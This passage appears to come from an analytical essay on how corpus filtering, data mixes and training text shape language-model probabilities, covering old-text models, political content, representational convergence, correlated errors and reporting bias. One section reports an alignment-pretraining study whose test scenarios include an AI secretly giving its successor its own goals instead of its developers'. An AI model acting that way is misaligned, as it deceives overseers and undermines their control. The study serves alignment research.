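The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the argument from inductive risk in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Douglas illustrates the value judgements in classifying data with studies of the chemical dioxin, in which pathologists had to label borderline growths in rats' livers as cancerous or harmless. Calling too many harmless could expose people to a dangerous chemical, while calling too many cancerous could lead to needless regulation.

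A filter makes the same kind of classification billions of times. Let q be the probability that a document is good, D the cost of dropping a good document, and K the cost of keeping a bad one. Keeping the document has the lower expected cost if (1 − q)K is less than qD, which means that q must be greater than

K ÷ (K + D).

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. We can also take a threshold that developers have used and calculate how bad one mistake would have to be, relative to the other, for that threshold to be right. Lucy and colleagues list many of these thresholds.

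| Filter | Threshold | Cost of wrongly keeping, relative to wrongly dropping |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, similarity to pages that Wikipedia cites | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA, English | 0.50 | 1 |
| Olmo 3, English | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| C4, English | 0.99 | 99 |

The last column is accurate only if the scores are calibrated, which they may not be, and scores from different classifiers aren't strictly comparable. The developers also may not have considered how bad each kind of error would be. The Olmo team, for example, followed the practice of an earlier corpus. But a threshold has these consequences whether or not anyone considered them, and they affect different people. If the language filter wrongly keeps a German page, the developer wastes a little computing power. If it wrongly drops English pages from Nigeria, the resulting model may predict Nigerian English less well, which would disadvantage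 the people who write it.

Some developers have followed Jeffrey's advice to assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. RedPajama-v2 is a huge pool of web text published with quality scores attached, so that other people can choose their own filters. Whoever trains a model must then make that choice, because training requires a definite body of text. GPT-3's developers avoided a strict threshold by sampling documents according to their scores, but they still had to decide how much weight each page would get. The encyclopaedia and forum example shows that such weights also change the model's probabilities. Jeffrey's reply also doesn't specify what the score is a probability of. For GPT-3, it was the probability that a page came from the reference texts rather than the general web, and somebody had to choose those texts.

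### Can measured performance replace judgement?

A better reply from developers is that they try several versions of a corpus and use the one that produces the best model, rather than relying on their own taste. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, reports that each added stage of filtering improved a small model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Results like this show that filters do more than enforce somebody's preferences. Such results also constrain developers, who may have to give up a favourite source if it makes the model worse.

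However, the best corpus depends on the test. Ettinger and colleagues optimised the mix of training data separately for question answering, mathematics and programming, and trained a model with a billion parameters on each mix. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

| Mix | Question answering | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
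| Optimised for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for programming | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Every optimised mix beats the natural proportions on all three measures, so some options can be ruled out by measurement alone. Choosing among the rest requires somebody to decide how much each ability matters. The same conflict appeared in midtraining. A mix with extra mathematics and code scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on open-ended questions, while one without them scored 27.5 and 72.5. The final mix scored 57.3 and 73.1, which Ettinger and colleagues call a "healthy balance". That seems fair, but a developer who wanted a mathematics tutor could reasonably disagree.

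Selecting data by benchmark scores also favours some kinds of text over others. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A developer who selects data only by scores on these benchmarks has no reason to include more of it, even if many users would benefit.

Selection by quality score can even favour text that resembles benchmark questions. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and had four quality classifiers rank them all. The classifier from the corpus DCLM put every question from two of the benchmarks in its top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, any such questions that had leaked onto the web would become about 20 times as common in the corpus. The Olmo team later trained its own classifier on some of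 the same instructions and Reddit answers as DCLM's. The team removed benchmark questions from its midtraining data, but not from the much larger pretraining corpus.

Godey and colleagues filtered the training data for their own models for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. Another language model judged these models' writing to be better than that of comparable models, but the benchmark scores were poor. The smallest model scored 51.8% on HellaSwag, against 68.3% for OLMo 2 1B. The researchers acknowledge that untested engineering choices may have contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Further training on a mix that included the benchmarks' own test questions made the scores competitive but the writing somewhat worse, so a high score is not always evidence of a better corpus.

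Some developers also have aims that no benchmark measures. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) required every source in their corpus for a Dutch model to be useful, lawfully reusable and largely free of harmful content. They left out Wikipedia, which GPT-3's developers had treated as a model of good writing, because its licence might restrict commercial use of the finished model. To replace it, they generated Dutch sentences from an open database of facts. They also avoided Reddit because of its offensive content, although the Olmo team used Reddit answers as examples of quality. The teams made different choices because they wanted different things from a corpus, not because any of them was mistaken about the facts.

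### Would an unfiltered crawl be free of judgement?

An unfiltered crawl is already a selection, so a developer can't avoid judgement by skipping the filters. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a paywall and sites whose owners have opted out, as van Oort and colleagues note. It also can't include conversations that nobody wrote down. The pages it does include get unequal weights. A page captured in all 104 snapshots would count 104 times, while a page that appeared just before the last snapshot would count once. These weights depend on the crawler's schedule and on how often other people copy a page, and neither is a better guide to how people use English than a developer's choices.

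An unfiltered crawl would still involve less judgement in one respect, because nobody would have ranked the pages by their content or writing quality. Someone who worried mainly about developers imposing their own views might therefore prefer it and accept more spam, pornography and repeated menus. But that preference is itself a judgement about which harms matter more. Keeping everything means setting the threshold at zero, which, by the formula above, is right only if keeping a bad document does no harm.

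## How much do the probabilities change with the corpus, and what does agreement between models show?

The frequencies in the encyclopaedia and forum example were invented, so they don't show how strongly a real model's probabilities depend on its corpus. To find out, some researchers have trained models on very unusual text, or changed one part of a corpus and kept the rest. Others have compared models that different companies built separately. If those models agree despite their different corpora, the choice of corpus may matter less than the example suggests.

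### Models trained only on old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same network design and amount of computation.

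To test how well Talkie predicted text about later history, they calculated its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. They measured the loss in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter. The average loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict, so this curve needs a comparison. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) provide one in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025 and scored several models on them.

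| Model | Last year of training text | Loss on events up to then, in bits per byte | Loss on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

The curve for Llama, a modern model from Meta, is nearly flat across the three centuries and falls slightly towards the present, so later events are not harder to predict in general. Llama's loss does rise for events after its last year of training, but there are only 38 of those. The gap for TypewriterLM is 0.369 bits per byte, which adds up to 22 bits over a description of 60 letters. A typical later event therefore gets about a four-millionth of the probability of a typical earlier one.

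Some later text got into both corpora. Talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues that date a journal by its first issue. Text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 came from a report series that began in 1882, and text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached an earlier version of the model through a legislative journal that began in 1789. They also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. At most 0.1% of the answers about later events gave the right year and a further correct detail. This is only limited evidence that little later text got in, because the best version of TypewriterLM did the same for just 6.2% of the events before 1914, and a model that recalls so little of its corpus would also reveal few leaks.

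Leaks make an old-text model look more like a modern one, so the true effect of the corpus on the loss is probably slightly larger than the measured effect. Scanning errors work in the opposite direction, because some of the difference between Talkie and its twin comes from bad scans rather than from what people wrote before 1931. Software transcribed every page of Talkie's corpus from paper, and it turned parts of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* into strings of stray symbols. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that training on such transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and that simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

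Talkie's average benchmark score was lower than its twin's, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and of working with numbers. The remaining gap is mostly in knowledge, and Levine and colleagues suspect that it comes from poor transcription and the subjects that old publications covered.

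### Knowledge, style and the method of testing

A model can give a sentence a low probability because the corpus contained nothing about its subject, or because the writers in the corpus would have phrased it differently. We can't separate these causes using the event descriptions, since modern writers wrote them all.

To separate topic from style, Luo and colleagues altered the passage-completion test HellaSwag. They removed passages that depend on knowledge or culture from after 1800, which left everyday subjects such as cooking and fishing. They then had a language model rewrite 2,048 of the remaining passages in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

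| Model | All passages | Everyday subjects only | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Removing modern subjects made little difference to any model. Rewriting the passages in older prose lowered the modern models' scores by 7 to 12 percentage points and raised TypewriterLM's by about 4. A 2026 model did the rewriting, so the older prose is an imitation. Clumsy rewriting could have made some passages harder for every model, but it can't explain why TypewriterLM improved.

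Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and compared them with modern Polish models. Kocur put older and newer words into matched sentences to hold the surrounding style constant. The largest old-text model, with 349 million parameters, gave words from after 1918 lower probabilities than words from the period, by about 3.1 bits per byte, while the modern models had no such gap. Given a passage in the old spelling, the old-text models also kept to that spelling, while the modern models did so only in part. The effect of the corpus is therefore not limited to English or to one team's methods.

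The most direct comparison of probabilities is in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from outside the Talkie team. It has 866 questions whose answers appear word for word in texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a history of Indian education that a nationalist physician published in 1922. A model passes if it gives the real answer a higher probability per token than the alternatives, which are either factually wrong or wrong for the period or the writer.

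| Model | Filling gaps in a passage | Writing as a particular person or publication | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Its modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

The two networks have the same design, so these differences come from the corpus, apart from chance variation in training. The gap is smallest for knowledge. On longer answers, some modern models did worse than random guessing. Underwood and colleagues attribute this to style, saying that these models assign a higher probability to a wrong answer that sounds modern than to an authentic right one. So a low next-token probability isn't good evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

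The ranking reverses when models write their own answers. Talkie filled only 1.5% of the gaps acceptably, compared with 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But writing one suitable answer differs from giving suitable probabilities to all the answers that people of the time might have written. Someone who wants to know how likely a phrase was in 1880 needs those probabilities, and Underwood and colleagues found that no model yet estimates them well enough for such research.

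### Changing only the text about AI

Old and new corpora differ in many ways at once, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied only the text about artificial intelligence. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens. The first model was trained on an ordinary web corpus. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the documents, which took out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% invented documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well in similar situations for the other.

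The test consisted of 4,174 questions addressed to an AI assistant, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Tice and colleagues call choices like the second misaligned. They based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and had generated the invented documents to match these. They held back the other 1,503, based on textbooks, to see whether the effect extended to situations the documents had not covered.

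| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The results for added good behaviour are strong evidence that a small part of a corpus can determine what a base model predicts in a particular kind of situation. The model may have learned only how to answer the matched questions, because each had about 2,800 documents of its own. The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions makes that explanation less convincing, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions.

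The mixture formula helps explain how 1% of the text can have such an effect. Suppose prefixes about an AI in a high-stakes dilemma are 400 times as common in the added documents as in the rest of the corpus. The added documents then supply 0.01 × 400 ÷ (0.01 × 400 + 0.99), or about 80%, of these prefixes. If the AI chooses badly in 45% of cases in the rest of the corpus and never in the added documents, the overall rate is about 0.2 × 0.45, or 9%.

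The figure of 400 is invented, and the same arithmetic fails for the other model. If the added AI systems always chose badly, the rate should rise to about 0.8 + 0.09, or 89%. Tice and colleagues used nearly as many documents of this kind, but the rate rose only from 45% to 51%, and it didn't rise at all on the held-out questions. Something other than the frequency of good and bad choices in the text must be affecting the predictions. Random guessing would give 50%, and both the ordinary model and the one with added bad behaviour averaged close to that, though such an average can hide definite preferences on individual questions.

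All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good behaviour made misaligned choices 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%, so pretraining still made a difference. But the model with added bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The model with added good behaviour also became slightly worse during post-training, perhaps because the safety examples dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests instead of deception or power-seeking.

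Adding the documents only near the end of training changed the base models more than spreading them throughout, even though it used about a tenth as many. A base model's probabilities therefore depend on the order of its training text as well as on the frequencies in it, so two developers who trained on the same documents in different orders could get noticeably different probabilities.

Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs with the same data. Chance variation in training could explain a difference of 6 points, but it is much less likely to explain differences of 34 to 36 points on two sets of questions.

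### Political text and political answers

The best survey of political text is not backed by a comparable experiment. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) took large random samples from the corpora of three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling method had missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in a test on news articles.

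The researchers then compared the corpora with the models on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they calculated a corpus's stance as

(S − O) ÷ (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To measure a model's stance, they asked it to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, using many wordings and 2,160 answers per statement.

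| Base model | Corpus | Correlation across eight issues |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| Falcon2 11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | 0.66 (not statistically significant) |

We would expect figures like these if models absorb political views from their corpora. But Ceron and colleagues describe them as "associative rather than causal", since nobody changed the political text and retrained the models. Eight issues are also very few data points. For Pythia, which often gave unusable answers, the plausible range extends from slightly below zero to 0.93.

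Another problem is that the corpora are similar, with stances that correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If Falcon2 correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with Dolma 3, then Falcon2 must correlate at 0.71 or more with Dolma 3, which it wasn't trained on. So a high correlation between a model and a corpus isn't enough to show that the model's views came from that corpus. Tice and colleagues demonstrated a causal effect of training data for another subject, which makes one plausible for politics. Measuring it would require training otherwise identical models on corpora with different political content.

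The correlation of 0.96 can also support the opposite conclusion. Three teams filtered their text in different ways and ended up with almost the same political profile, so the filtering may have mattered less than one might fear. The corpora for Falcon2 and Pythia differed clearly from Dolma 3 in how strongly they leaned on foreign policy and economic liberalism, but all three leaned in the same direction on every issue.

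### Do separately built models converge?

If models built by different people from different data become more alike as they improve, the obvious explanation is that they are all approaching something that doesn't depend on who built them. This is the best argument for calling their probabilities objective. We trust a birdwatcher's identification for a similar reason when it is based on both colour and song.

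*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its best-known form. It proposes that the internal representations of different networks, which are long lists of numbers, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, with images and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

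Their main test compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten images that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The image's score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, so two matches out of ten give 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores, although they had learned only from text.

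Huh and colleagues also gave reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied tasks leaves fewer possibilities, and larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best of them. Dalla Riva's theorem offers similar support, since a model can reach the lowest loss only if it distinguishes world states that lead to different text. But Huh and colleagues acknowledged that models that learn from different senses may never match completely, because touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

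Later tests have weakened the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Some measures rise with the length of the lists of numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards similar overall arrangements largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items are near each other, but not about how near they are.

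This correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend along with the false one, so overall convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but also notes that different measures of similarity disagree.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement extends to details. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. With millions of images, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between the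 models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, so that the number of neighbours grew with its size, the agreement stayed stable. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that agreement had levelled off as language models improved.

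*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) suggests that poor captions partly caused the levelling off. It measured how well each of 21 language models agreed with a vision model, and correlated that agreement with the language model's score on a broad knowledge test. The correlation was 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 for careful descriptions of photographs. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. Agreement was not significantly related to scores in mathematics. On good captions, agreement was a little above 0.3 between text and image models and about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

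Even complete convergence in this sense would leave two gaps in the argument for objectivity, the first of them philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity can't determine what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, correlation alone doesn't settle whether it represents horses or a mixed category of horses and badly lit cows. Two networks could share the mixed category. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks have similar internal arrangements but objects to the Platonic explanation, because Huh and colleagues describe reality as a set of events with a probability distribution, and events are not a representation for other representations to converge on.

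The second gap is between representations and next-token probabilities. Two models can both place tea near coffee, yet after "The tea was" one can give "hot" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.4. None of the tests with images compares such probabilities. The tests are evidence that models learn similar categories, which is a reason to expect the models to generalise in similar ways. But a developer who doubles the share of recipes in a corpus could change the probability of "hot" without changing those categories.

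### Shared mistakes

Agreement between models would be better evidence of a common reality if they agreed mainly when they were right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they agree when they are wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

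Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also cite a study by Wenger and Kenett of creative tasks, which have no correct answer. In that study, different language models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's did. Shared training text or similar post-training could explain that similarity, but a common reality can't.

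Comparing the models with random choice exaggerates how much they have in common, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose people who don't know an answer choose the three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two of them choosing independently would then agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of the time. Some of the 60% may come from tempting wrong options or from errors in the answer key. That wouldn't make the agreement better evidence of truth, since the models would still be wrong together.

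*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect. In its test, models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it.

### Why agreement needs independence

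How much a second opinion adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, both will accept the same false claim at a rate of

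p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model were wrong on 10% of false claims and another on 5%, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. If the first model also made every error the second made, both would be wrong on 5%, even though their individual error rates were the same.

We can use this formula to calculate how much agreement should raise our confidence. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and each model accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If one model accepts a claim, it is true with probability 0.9. The table gives the probability when both models accept it, assuming the same correlation for true and false claims.

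| Correlation between errors | Both accept a true claim | Both accept a false claim | Probability that a jointly accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 1.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 83.3% | 3.3% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing, just as a second copy of a newspaper can't confirm the first.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations in 15 open-weight models from five families. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Mixing families barely reduced the rate at which both accepted a false claim, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.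 Using more accurate models therefore helps more than using models from different companies.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula shows how that can happen. If n estimates are equally reliable and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

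n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With nine estimates and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 2.0. With a million, it would be only 2.3.

The same reasoning applies to the political profiles of the corpora. Three corpora with a correlation of 0.96 may not be independent evidence, because most of the text in such corpora comes from web pages whose writers may have copied from the same sources. Their agreement shows that the teams' filters didn't create the common profile, but it can't show that the profile matches what people in general think, because people who write little on the web are missing from all three.

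### What old-text models add

Levine and colleagues observe that modern models are all closely related, because their developers trained them on the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. This makes it hard to tell from modern models alone which of their shared features come from language and human culture and which come from the web. An old-text model such as Talkie provides more independent evidence because its training text predates the web. If Talkie and a modern model agree, copying from the web can't be the reason, unless later text leaked into Talkie's training data.

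In the comparison so far, the effect of the corpus depends on the kind of prediction. Talkie and its twin score similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, which suggests that models can learn these from almost any large collection of English. Talkie can also write very short Python programs after seeing a few examples, although its corpus predates digital computers. When given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. On events, vocabulary and style, the old and new models' probabilities differ so much that it makes little sense to ask which are correct for English as a whole.

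Similar average scores are weak evidence of similar probabilities. If two models each answer half the questions on a test correctly, they might succeed on the same half or on opposite halves. A stricter test would give both models the same prefixes and compare their whole distributions, separating prefixes about timeless subjects from those about modern ones. It would use base models, because Talkie's developers used Anthropic's Claude to judge and improve its answers during post-training, and after post-training, an earlier version wrote in the bulleted style of web articles.

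Even in a perfect version of this test, the two models would not be fully independent. Modern corpora contain many old books, and modern authors learned from older ones. Both models also learned from English-language publications through the same kind of network. If Victorian encyclopaedias and modern websites repeat the same mistaken belief, Talkie and its twin will both assign it a high probability, and their agreement will reflect how long people have been repeating it. Comparing them with models trained on other languages would remove some of this shared influence, and Kocur's Polish models are a small start.

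## Do the probabilities of words give the probabilities of events?

Even a model that matched its corpus perfectly would give only the probability that a text continues in a certain way. Someone who asks a model about tomorrow's rain or a diagnosis usually wants an event probability, the probability that something happens in the world.

### One coin, three correct answers

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the same question about a biased coin can have three correct outputs, depending on whether the task is to estimate the distribution of text, give the best answer, or estimate the distribution of events. Suppose the coin lands heads in 60% of tosses, but 75% of the sentences about it in a corpus end in "heads" because writers tend to prefer that word.

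| Task | Correct probability for "heads" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text about the toss | 0.75 | It matches what people write |
| Give the best single guess | 1 | Always guessing heads is right in 60% of tosses |
| Report the probability of the event | 0.6 | It matches the coin |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, even though the coin's probability of heads is not 100%. This is right in 60% of tosses, while guessing heads at random 60% of the time is right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

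Small changes in a prompt can change the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows those words in the corpus. When the prompt instead quotes those words and asks for the most likely next word, the probability of "are" should be close to 1 if "are" is the most frequent continuation. Wagner and Abend criticise Hu and Levy (2023) for expecting the two probabilities to be the same.

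The probabilities of words match the probabilities of events under some conditions. If a coin landed heads 60% of the time, and every writer saw the toss and reported it faithfully, "heads" would be the next word in 60% of the sentences. If the writers had to predict the toss, the probabilities would match only if they estimated the coin's bias correctly and guessed at random in proportion to it. Writers who want to be right have no reason to guess that way.

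The probability a model gives to an assertion can also reflect how many people believe it. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers "Earth is round" 80% of the time, "Earth is flat" 10% of the time and "Not sure" 10% of the time, roughly as American adults did in a 2022 survey. These figures show how common each opinion is and are useless as the probability that the Earth is flat. The model would also assert without qualification that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. A model that fits its training text well will reproduce this mixture unless something in the text marks which claims are established.

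Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write the probability as part of its answer, which they call second-order prediction. The most accurate answer about the coin is then "60%", so training for accuracy no longer pushes the output towards 1. In the conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts*, they call this the only theoretically sound method, but they concede in the paper that the probabilities models write are often poor.

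### Reporting bias

People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme named this "reporting bias" in 2013. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats the standard example that "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" appeared 4.32 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. How often each phrase appears depends on how common the colour is and on how often people mention it when they write about a banana. If 90% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 10% are green, writers must mention the colour of a green banana about 39 times as often as that of a yellow one (4.32 × 9). Counts of the two phrases can't separate these factors,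 so they don't show how many bananas are green.

Paik and colleagues also asked people to rate how often 521 familiar objects appear in each of 11 colours. In the books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. For the objects with one typical colour, the colour mentioned most often in the books matched people's top choice only 43.9% of the time. The best of the language models, RoBERTa, matched it 42.9% of the time.

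Larger models soon did much better on the same objects. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM with prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". Given five examples, the largest versions gave the typical colour for 82.3% and 80.8% of the single-colour objects. Without examples, the figures were 71.2% and 53.0%. As PaLM grew, its probabilities moved closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the counts in books.

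This is good evidence that a model can learn facts from text that reports them unevenly. But the result is partly due to the prompt, since few people would continue "most bananas have the color" with "green". Liu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned how writers use "most". The same model could correctly give "green" a higher probability than "yellow" after "She bought a bunch of", if that is how people write. The text-only distribution is closer to the facts after some prefixes than others, and a user has to know which prefixes those are.

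All the models in these colour tests date from 2022 or earlier, and colour is a fairly easy case because books do sometimes mention that bananas are yellow. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* studies models trained on captioned images and argues that making them larger doesn't make up for information that everyone leaves out of the captions. The same is plausible for text-only models, because a larger network can use weak evidence better but can't use evidence that the corpus doesn't contain.

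### One event, many wordings

Even without reporting bias, the probability of a phrase is usually lower than the probability of its meaning. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of that answer is divided among its wordings, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the others.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, while another prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total stays at 0.60. Comparing single phrases can also produce the wrong answer. If the 0.60 were split equally among three wordings, each would have 0.20,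 and "routine follow-up" with 0.25 would be the most probable phrase.

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings works when their meanings are clear. An answer like "probably heads" is harder to classify, as Wagner and Abend point out, and a long answer may describe several events at once.

### What calibration measures

The usual test of event probabilities is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that a forecaster who gives the annual average every day is also calibrated, but not very useful.

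Suppose the answer to 500 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions is "yes". One forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time. Another gives it 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest, and the answer is "yes" to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second's forecasts are much more informative, with an average log loss of 0.325 nats compared with 0.693 for the first.

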